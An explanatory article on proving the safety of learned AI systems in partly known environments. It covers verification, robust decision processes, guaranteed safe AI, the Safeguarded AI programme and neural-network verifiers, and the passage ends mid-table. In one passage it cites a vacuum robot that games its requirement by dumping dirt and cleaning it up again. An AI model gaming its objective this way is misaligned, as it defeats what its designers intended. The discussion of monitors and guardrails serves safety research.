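# Guaranteeing the safety of a learned AI system before deployment in a partly known environment

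## What a safety guarantee says and what it leaves open

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that, under stated assumptions, the system's behaviour meets a requirement, either always or with at least a given probability. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass rigorous certification before use. AI systems in dangerous jobs need similar assurance, but it is harder to provide because many of them learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and many act in places their designers know only in part, such as a street or a hospital ward. Disciplines working on this problem include statistics, control engineering, machine learning and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that hardware and software do what they should.

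Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article that first appeared in 2015 and formed the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures, gave the general form of a theorem about a verified system:

*If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.*

The guarantee is a theorem of the form "if φ, then ψ". Here φ (phi) stands for the environment assumptions, which are everything the proof assumes about the world in which the system acts. The specification, ψ (psi), is the formal statement of the behaviour that the designers require or forbid. If φ is false, the theorem remains true but gives no information about what the system will do.

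Later work has kept this form and elaborated its parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three components: a world model (a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions), a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification using the world model. The verifier may deliver a proof that covers every input, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or, more weakly, an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation. In each case the guarantee holds relative to the world model, which should cover all potential future effects of the system that bear on the specification. Someone could conceivably write such a model for a machine in one building, but it is hard to see who could write one for a system that acts across the whole internet.

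### A robot and a stairwell

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot carries parcels along the corridors of one floor of an office building. Its designers have divided the floor into square cells and mapped only some of them. Each time the robot drives towards a cell, its wheels may slip, and it then ends up in a cell next to the one it aimed for. The probability of a slip is between 1% and 5% per cell, but nobody knows the exact value. The floor also has an open stairwell, and the robot must never fall into it.

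In words, φ is roughly that the stairwell is where the map shows it, and that the unmapped parts of the floor may hold walls and furniture but no other drop. Under φ, the wheels also slip with a probability between 1% and 5% per cell, and a slip never carries the robot more than one cell off course. The specification ψ is that the robot never enters a cell of the stairwell.

For this φ and ψ, a proof can be simple. Suppose the robot aims only for cells that do not touch the stairwell, and always has such a cell within reach. A slip puts it at most one cell away from its target, so it cannot go over the edge, whatever the probability of a slip. But the proof depends on that one-cell limit, and would fail on a wet floor where the robot could slide two cells.

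If the only route to an office runs for ten cells along the edge of the stairwell, the designers cannot guarantee that the robot will never fall, only that the probability of a fall is below some limit. In the worst case, where every slip beside the edge ends in a fall, the chance of falling on one trip is about 10% if the wheels slip 1% of the time and about 40% if they slip 5% of the time. The limit the designers can guarantee therefore depends on how slippery the floor is, which they do not know exactly.

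### Where a proved system can still fail

Russell and colleagues name two ways a verified system can turn out badly. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, or the requirement ψ may not capture what people wanted. They separately discuss, as part of verification, failures caused by a gap between the proof and the physical machine.

Once a machine leaves the laboratory, some of the assumptions made about its environment ordinarily turn out to be false. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes "unknown unknowns", aspects of the environment that nobody anticipated when designing the system and that no model can therefore contain. The danger is greatest where a system works in a setting its designers did not have in mind, where the setting changes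 over time, or where the system itself changes it. For example, the owner may move the robot to another floor, the cleaners may switch to a new polish, or the robot's repeated trips may wear the corridor floor smooth. One partial remedy is to declare an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is permitted to act, such as "this floor, when dry", but a person or a device must then detect when the floor is wet.

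The gap between the proof and the machine is easier to overlook, because "verified" sounds as if it described the machine itself. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) explains that verification relates two mathematical abstractions, in its example one of a chip and one of the designers' intentions. For a chip with a verified design to work, the factory must still make it correctly, someone must install it correctly, and it must receive correct data and the right power. For the robot, the motor must also turn the wheels when the software issues the command.

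Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dirt container. It can therefore meet the requirement perfectly by endlessly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is, not how much dirt the robot collects. The delivery robot's ψ has a similar flaw, since the robot could avoid falling into a stairwell by never leaving its charging station.

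False assumptions and faulty requirements can also combine. Suppose the designers had written ψ as "stay two cells away from the stairwell *on the map*", and the map is wrong. The robot then satisfies ψ but still falls. The same ψ would have caused no harm with a correct map, so one could reasonably blame either the map or the wording.

Engineers divide the work of preventing such failures into verification and validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?"). Validation means checking that the specification and the environment assumptions fit what people want and how the world is ("Did I build the right system?"). Only verification can end in a proof. Russell and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify a specification, because "desirable" behaviour has no separate formal definition to check ψ against. They add that, in ordinary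 software, writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code.

### The best case: a verified operating-system kernel

The standard example of what proof can achieve under suitable conditions is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of a computer's software that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as an abstract specification prescribes. They used refinement, which means describing the kernel at several levels of detail and showing that every step the detailed version can take corresponds to a step the more abstract version allows. Any property that holds for every behaviour the specification allows therefore also holds for the code. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to this kernel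 and the rest on general tools and research.

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. The figure is the project's own, but it is more believable because the project also reports that developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel over the same period. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports a similar pattern for CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. None of the problems found were in the verified parts. They were in the specification and in the parts that users have to take on trust, most of them in the final stage that prints the machine instructions. Proof mostly moves failures into the assumptions and the specification rather than eliminating them.

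The assumptions behind the proofs of the seL4 kernel are few enough to list. The project's technical page *What the Proofs Assume* includes the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on one type of processor) and some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the correct management of memory caches, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. The proofs don't cover a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. A reviewer deciding whether to trust the kernel can still examine these items one at a time, which is much less work than scrutinizing the whole program.

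Ordinary software is correct or incorrect with respect to a fixed, known model of the machine that runs it, whereas robots and similar systems work in environments that, as Russell and colleagues write, the designer knows at best partially. The seL4 kernel also faces something unknown, the programs that people will run on it. Klein and colleagues dealt with this by assuming nothing about how those programs behave. Their proof allows a user program to alter any memory it is allowed to change, in any way, so the result covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs. This is possible because user programs reach the kernel only through a few well-defined entry points.

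The same approach fails for the robot. If the floor may do anything, it may slide the robot into the stairwell from any cell, so no design is safe. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. A model that allows every conceivable behaviour by other road users produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless, and it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that the model should include. Designers therefore have to rule out some behaviours of the environment, and they may rule out one that can occur.

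### Why missing knowledge leads to learning

If the designers knew the whole map and the exact slip probability, they could compute a good route in advance. Since they do not, they can let the robot find one by experience, in a simulator or in a corridor without a stairwell. Russell and colleagues observe that one reason for using learning algorithms is that designers lack some knowledge at design time.

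The usual framework for a machine that learns by acting is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error using a numerical signal. Its basic model is the Markov decision process, presented in its standard form in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). At each moment the environment is in some state *s*, which for the robot might consist of its cell, its parcel and its battery charge. The system takes an action *a*, such as "drive north". The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function gives each step a numerical score and so defines the goal of training. A policy, usually written π, is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state, and is now often a neural network.

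A single reward is a poor guide to action, because a step that looks good now may lead somewhere bad. Designers therefore work with the value function, the total future reward to expect from a state under a given policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on. E is the average over all chance outcomes when the system starts in *s* and follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a delivery earns 10 points, γ is 0.9 and the robot is certain to deliver on its third step, that delivery adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the value of the robot's current state.

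A reward function is not a specification, because it lets deliveries offset falls. Suppose a parcel earns 10 points, a fall loses 100, and the discount factor is 0.9. A certain fall on the fiftieth step then lowers the present value by only 0.9⁴⁹ × 100, or about 0.6. A policy that delivers one parcel on the next step and drives into the stairwell 49 steps later therefore has a value of about 9.4, while standing still has a value of 0. The requirement ψ does not allow this trade-off. Designers can raise the penalty or the discount factor, but a sum of rewards always trades falls against parcels at some rate.

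### Why learning makes verification harder

The seL4 team wrote its code to make the proof easier. It banned several features of the C language that would have complicated the reasoning, and it could verify the program one function at a time. Training, by contrast, optimizes a neural network only for reward. The resulting policy is a large set of numbers with no separate functions to verify, and Seshia and colleagues expected that formal reasoning about even a network that is no longer being trained would require new methods of abstraction.

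Parts of a learned system may also lack a specification. Seshia and colleagues ask how one would specify a module that distinguishes people from other objects. The robot's camera poses the same problem, since nobody has a formula that separates images of a stairwell's edge from images of a dark carpet. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole machine ("keep a minimum distance from any object") and leaving the module without an exact specification. This helps with ψ, but the proof must still cover a component that nobody has described exactly. Another option is to use statistical theory to infer limits on error from samples, though Russell and colleagues warned that useful limits can require prohibitively many samples.

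One proposed way to avoid modelling the real environment is to prove that the system acts correctly *given what it knows*. Such a proof is useful because it rules out reasoning errors, but the robot could still enter the stairwell if what it has learned about the floor is wrong.

A guarantee also depends on whether the system keeps learning after release. If designers freeze it beforehand, whatever they proved about its policy remains proved, though the world can still drift away from φ. Further learning changes the policy itself, so the proof may no longer apply. Verifying a changed system can take substantial work even under good conditions. After one late addition that touched less than 5% of the seL4 kernel's code, Klein and colleagues needed about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, to verify the kernel again. In a neural network, a single training step can alter every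 parameter. Leahy and colleagues consider systems that would check, after each change, how far their original verification still holds and even renew it themselves, but they note that somebody would then have to verify the checker. Systems that rewrite their own code also raise logical difficulties.

Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a robot, or a far more general system, therefore faces three questions. How strong a φ-to-ψ guarantee, if any, is possible for a system that learns in an environment its designers only partly know? When is it justified to deploy a system whose guarantee is incomplete? Why are goals the hardest part to check, even when the designers can read the reward function, the policy and the value function in full?

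## Modelling an environment that is only partly known

Designers who do not know how slippery a floor is can include that uncertainty in the world model so that the guarantee accounts for it. One way is to give each possible level of slipperiness a probability, as Bayesian statisticians do. Another is to list the possible levels without assigning probabilities. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possibilities but have no good grounds for judging how likely each one is.

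The two approaches give different answers even for the delivery robot on its ten-cell route beside the stairwell, where every slip ends in a fall. Since the robot must cross all ten cells without slipping, a slip probability of *p* per cell makes the probability of a fall

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This comes to 9.6% if *p* is 1% and 40.1% if *p* is 5%.

### A probability for each model

Suppose the designers consider only two floors, one with a slip rate of 1% and one with 5%, and think them equally likely. The probability of a fall is 9.6% on the first floor and 40.1% on the second, so the overall probability is their average, about 25%. If the robot then crosses 100 cells of the same floor without slipping, the probability that it is on the slippery floor drops from 50% to 1.6% by Bayes' rule, and the predicted chance of a fall drops to about 10%.

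This makes good use of data, but the 25% reflects the designers' beliefs as much as the building. The risk is not 25% on either floor. If the building has the slippery floor, this robot and every other robot the owner buys for the same corridor will fall on 40% of their trips. A safety inspector therefore can't use the average as a limit that holds for this particular building.

### A set of models and its worst case

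A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of tables. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) traces the idea to work by Satia and Lave in 1973 and credits two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, with a more complete theory. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) treats the problem as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the table from the set under which that policy performs worst.

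If the opponent may choose separately for each state and action, the best value the designer can guarantee from a state *s* satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

Here U(s,a) is the set of transition probabilities that the designers consider possible when the system takes action *a* in state *s*. The sum over all possible next states s′ gives the expected value of the next state. The minimum selects the probabilities in U(s,a) that make this value lowest, and the maximum selects the action with the best worst case. Without the minimum, this would be the ordinary equation for the value of the best policy. A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the values settle.

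The ten cells beside the stairwell illustrate the equation. The reward is 1 for reaching the end of the route and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value is the probability of reaching the end. In each cell the opponent chooses the slip rate between 1% and 5% that lowers the value most. This is always 5%, so each cell multiplies the value by 0.95. After ten cells the value is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, and the probability of a fall is at most 40.1%.

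Unlike the 25% average, this limit holds for every floor in the set. But the designers chose the set, and a different choice gives a different guarantee for the same robot on the same floor:

| Slip rates in the set | Guaranteed limit on the probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 18.3% |
| 1% to 5% | 40.1% |
| 1% to 10% | 65.1% |
| 0% to 100% | 100% |

If the real slip rate is 8%, the robot falls on 56.6% of its trips. The limits in the first two rows are then badly wrong. The limit in the third row is correct, but hardly anyone would deploy a robot based on it. In practice the set often comes from data, and its size reflects how confident the designers want to be in their estimate, as *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes. A guarantee built on a 95% confidence interval for the slip rate may therefore be wrong, because the interval may not contain the true rate.

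Planning for the worst case can also change what the robot does. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and a fall loses 20. Ignoring discounting, the route beside the stairwell averages 7.1 points on the 1% floor and −2.0 on the 5% floor. Designers who think the two floors equally likely expect about 2.5 points and send the robot. Designers who plan for the worst case use the same figures but leave it at the charging station, because the floor might be the 5% one.

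Some sets are much harder to compute with than others. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, so no known method stays fast on all large cases. Most work therefore assumes that the set is "rectangular", meaning that the opponent chooses afresh in each state or for each action. This makes the problem tractable but can discard knowledge. Grand-Clément uses an example with two actions, which lead to a good outcome with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. In the robot's case, the cleaners might have polished exactly one of two corridors, and the robot always falls in the polished one. If nobody knows which corridor it is, the robot can limit its risk to 50% by choosing with a coin toss. But a model that treats each corridor separately also allows for both being polished, so its worst case is a certain fall. The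 resulting guarantee is still true, but it is more pessimistic than the designers' knowledge justifies.

### People in the corridor

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest modelling people nondeterministically. The world model lists the ways each person might behave, without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them.

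For the robot, φ could allow a person in the corridor to stand still or to step into any neighbouring cell at each moment. If the robot enters only cells that nobody can reach in the same moment, the designers can prove that it never drives into anyone, without modelling human psychology. However, they cannot prove that the parcel will ever arrive, because φ allows a person to stand in a doorway all day. They must also exclude some behaviours, such as a person picking up the robot and throwing it down the stairs.

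Nondeterminism suits requirements that a machine can meet by limiting its own actions. It helps much less when harm depends on a person's decisions. If a program gives advice and the model of the environment lets the reader respond in any way, the possible responses always include terrible acts, so the verifier has to reject every piece of advice.

### How small errors grow

Even a careful model will be slightly wrong. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how much this matters. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability of any event at the next step differs from the real one by at most ε, and that each step's reward lies between 0 and R. Then for any policy, the value computed in the model and the value in the real world differ by at most

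γ · ε · R / (1 − γ)²

The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count, and the limit on the error grows with its square. This is because a longer horizon has more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each mistake can affect all later rewards. With R = 1, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the two values can differ by up to 9.9 out of a possible total of 100. With γ = 0.999, the limit is 999 out of a possible 1,000, so the designers learn almost nothing from it.

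A simpler bound applies to the probability of an accident. If a policy is provably safe in the model for *n* steps, and the chance that the real world diverges from the model is at most ε at each step, then the two agree for all *n* steps, and the policy is safe in the real world, with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Dalrymple and colleagues give this formula as a very simple example of how to allow for doubts about a model. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 37%. A robot that makes one move per second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours.

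The 37% is a lower limit and may be far too pessimistic, since most errors in a model of a corridor do not send the robot down the stairs. But by this reasoning, designers who want to promise a 99% chance of safety over the same 10,000 steps need a model that errs at most about once in a million steps. Designers could instead make a promise that covers a shorter period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

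Shorter periods do not help if the model is wrong about the same thing every time. Both formulas also assume that ε is small everywhere the system might go, but a model learned from data is usually accurate only where data were plentiful. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in the central corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely visited, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain none of the forklifts that use it. A system that searches for the best plan tends to find such places, since a route with an unrecorded danger looks better than it is. Delgrange proposes estimating the model's error separately for each region and marking the shortcut as uncertified, but the paper is a research agenda, and the estimates available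 so far are conservative and often static.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues coined the term "guaranteed safe AI" for proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the delivery robot.

| Level | World model | For the delivery robot |
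|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Nobody writes down what the training corridors had in common |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts what the camera will see next |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already trust | The designers check that it gives enough weight to known models of friction |
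| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers have read and approved every model of the floor |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A proof links the slip rate to the physics of wheel and floor |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The software never commands more than walking speed, whatever the floor |

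A single system can mix levels. For instance, the seL4 kernel's proof comes close to level 5 in its treatment of user programs, while designers would have to accept a lower level for a robot's interactions with people. Even level 4 leaves gaps, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on the state of human cells as well as the laws of physics, and somebody has to measure that state.

One application in the paper is a self-driving car, whose world model is a set of traffic scenarios with models of the road, the weather, other road users and the car's own parts. The specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others. While the car drives, monitors check whether the assumptions behind the scenarios still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. The backup only has to satisfy a smaller core specification, and its world model makes weaker assumptions.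 In the notation of the previous section, the designers prove a demanding ψ for the main system under a strong φ, and a modest ψ for the backup under a weak φ. This seems a sensible way to use partial knowledge, but it depends on the monitors detecting in time that the strong assumptions have failed. The verifier must also handle the car's neural networks, for which there are separate methods.

### A limit on harm from competing theories

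At the lower levels of the scale, a machine learns the world model, and several theories may fit the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to act cautiously without settling on one. It starts from a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all of which fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but it is not known which. A majority vote could go wrong because that member may be in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability cannot be higher.

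Actual theories differ in plausibility, so the method weights them. For a situation and proposed action *x*, and data D, it selects the theory τ (tau) with the largest product

P(τ | D) · P(harm | x, τ, D)

The first factor is the probability of the theory given the data, and the second is the probability of harm if the theory is true. The probability of harm under the selected theory is the limit, and a guardrail blocks the action if this limit is too high.

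Bengio and colleagues prove that this method eventually stops underestimating the probability of harm, provided that the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source and that the true theory started with a probability above zero. With enough data, the true theory becomes more probable than any other. The selected theory is at most as probable as the true one, but the product of its probability and the probability of harm it predicts is at least as large. The probability of harm it predicts must therefore be at least as large as the true probability.

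The theorem does not establish when the limit starts to hold. In the example of the robot's two floors, with equal probabilities at the start, the method still selects the slippery floor after 20 cells without a slip, and the limit for the ten-cell route is 40.1%. After 35 cells without a slip, it switches to the other floor, and the limit falls to 9.6%. If the floor is the slippery one, the robot has about a 17% chance of crossing 35 cells without slipping, and the designers would then accept a limit of 9.6% when the true risk was 40.1%. More data would correct the mistake, but only if the robot survived long enough to collect it.

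A robot's observations are not independent, since what it has learned affects where it drives next. Bengio and colleagues derive separate results for such data. The limits in these results hold only with a given probability, and raising that probability generally makes them looser.

The assumption that the true theory is among those considered is harder to defend. If the true theory is missing, the probabilities tend to concentrate on the theories that come closest to predicting the data, and these can be wrong about the cases that matter. Suppose the corridor is wet one morning in a thousand. A theory that ignores water predicts nearly every observation correctly but gives no warning on the wet morning. The method therefore has the same weakness as a robust decision process, whose guarantee fails if the true floor lies outside the set. It does spare developers from defining harm formally,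 but they need data that carry information about harm instead. The paper leaves how to produce such data to future work.

### Can anyone build an adequate model?

Critics argue that nobody has a model that contains the truth about the dangers that worry people most, and that nobody will have one soon. Dickson (2024) makes this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that the program would not fail through its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so such a proof does not address the other roughly 80%.

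Biology is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require a physical simulation of the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has some 36 trillion cells. The body's starting state would also have to be measured, and a project that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be very valuable even without advanced AI, so if such proofs were remotely practical, some would already exist.

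Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 20 or 45, and it may be enough for a safety proof. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps much that cannot. Ammann suggests checking each protein of a virus against each protein on the surface of human cells. Showing that no pair lets the virus in would be enough to prove that it cannot infect people, without simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of an overapproximation.

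This answers the demand for whole-body simulation well, but it does not fully meet the objection. Someone must still establish that the model of protein interactions never misses a real one, and only experiments can support that claim. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson had pointed out that a person could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell, whether or not the virus could enter it. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, defended a narrower aim in the discussion below Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. This looks much more achievable, because the board would judge the biology and the proof would not have to cover it.

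The two sides disagree less about modelling individual people than the tone of the debate suggests. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and considers it less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates, because engineers understand them well and the behaviour of many customers averages out. Dalrymple and colleagues grant, however, that people may be unable to write a sufficiently accurate model of a whole economy by hand. Even an environment made entirely of software can be too large to model. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description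 of every system that the program might reach.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that testing also rests on assumptions, since a tester assumes that the conditions of use will resemble those of the test. But making assumptions explicit helps only if someone can check them. A reviewer can work through the few pages of assumptions behind the seL4 kernel. A learned model with millions of parameters is explicit in a much weaker sense, which is why the upper levels of the scale require human audits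 or proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not show that such a model would be adequate for verification. A system can cause harm by finding one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The system's ability to predict may also be encoded in a network that no human can interpret.

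### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a research programme to test these ideas in practice. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

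In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a funding round for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon acquire most of the necessary skills without the programme's help. He thought it more likely than not that the round would have ended with no winner.

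Ammann later took over as director and set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that the agency moved the £18 million it had reserved for training models to software tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme's first field of application is now cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, adds that the agency dropped a planned call for projects to apply the approach to physical systems. ARIA says it did so because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A new call, open until 1 July 2026, invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them.

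The work on physical systems so far is preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and began working with industrial partners. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices.

The agency attributed the change of course to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. It did not report that anyone had tried to model a physical system and failed, so the change does not prove the critics right. But the programme has moved to software, where the environment is easiest to describe, and the cancelled call would have tested the more ambitious claim. Human judgement will still be needed under the new plan, even as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann writes that as AI agents take over the search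 for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully.

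## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Even a perfect model of the floor would not make the delivery robot safe, because its policy could still choose the wrong action. A guarantee therefore has to cover the policy too, which is usually a neural network. A neural network is a large formula made of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

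ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A trained network's weights are fixed, so anyone who has them knows the exact formula the network computes. A network verifier is a program that takes the weights, a set of possible inputs and a property that the outputs should have for every input in the set. Unless it runs out of time, it returns either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is an input for which the property fails. A proof covers every input in the set, even if there are infinitely many, whereas testing can check only some of them.

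### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets the delivery robot's speed from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The output is the speed in kilometres per hour, and the designers want to prove that it never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This upper bound on y is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 2.5, because it comes from adding the maximum values of h₁ and h₂. The two neurons can't both reach 2 at once, since h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ only when x₂ is −1.

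Linear bound propagation keeps track of this connection by writing each bound in terms of the inputs. When z lies between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, and the upper bound on the speed drops from 4 to 3. The bound is still loose because the straight line passes above the bend in the ReLU. For example, when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, each hidden neuron equals 1, but the line allows values up to 1.5.

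The verifier can remove the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU is either "on", passing its sum through unchanged, or "off", with an output of zero. In the example, three cases are enough:

- If h₁ is off, y equals h₂, which is at most 2.
- If both are on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

The speed therefore never exceeds 2, and the property holds. When h₁ is off, the interval bound on h₂ is enough to prove the property, so that case needs no further splitting. Computing bounds and splitting only where they are too loose is called branch and bound.

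Splitting alone would be infeasible for larger networks, since 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Good bounds reduce this number by showing that many neurons are always on, or always off, for the inputs in question. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the best current tools run linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. Some tools also split the set of inputs, and several begin by searching for a counterexample, since finding one immediately disproves the property.

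### Collision avoidance for aircraft

An early success was the verification of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, and its five outputs score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. Reluplex adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to ReLUs. One such property might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

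These networks are now a standard test for verifiers. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all 186. The property held in 139 problems and failed in 47. A failure means the network's advice violates the property for at least one combination of inputs, which would not necessarily lead to a collision. Engineers must then decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

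ACAS Xu suits this method well because it has few inputs and each has a physical meaning, so an expert can write down which situations a rule should cover.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

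That percentage is weak evidence about networks in general, because the teams voted on which sets of questions to include in the main track. The results for individual sets are more informative. For four sets, the table gives the highest number of proofs and counterexamples that any one tool found without an error.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
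| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictors of how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
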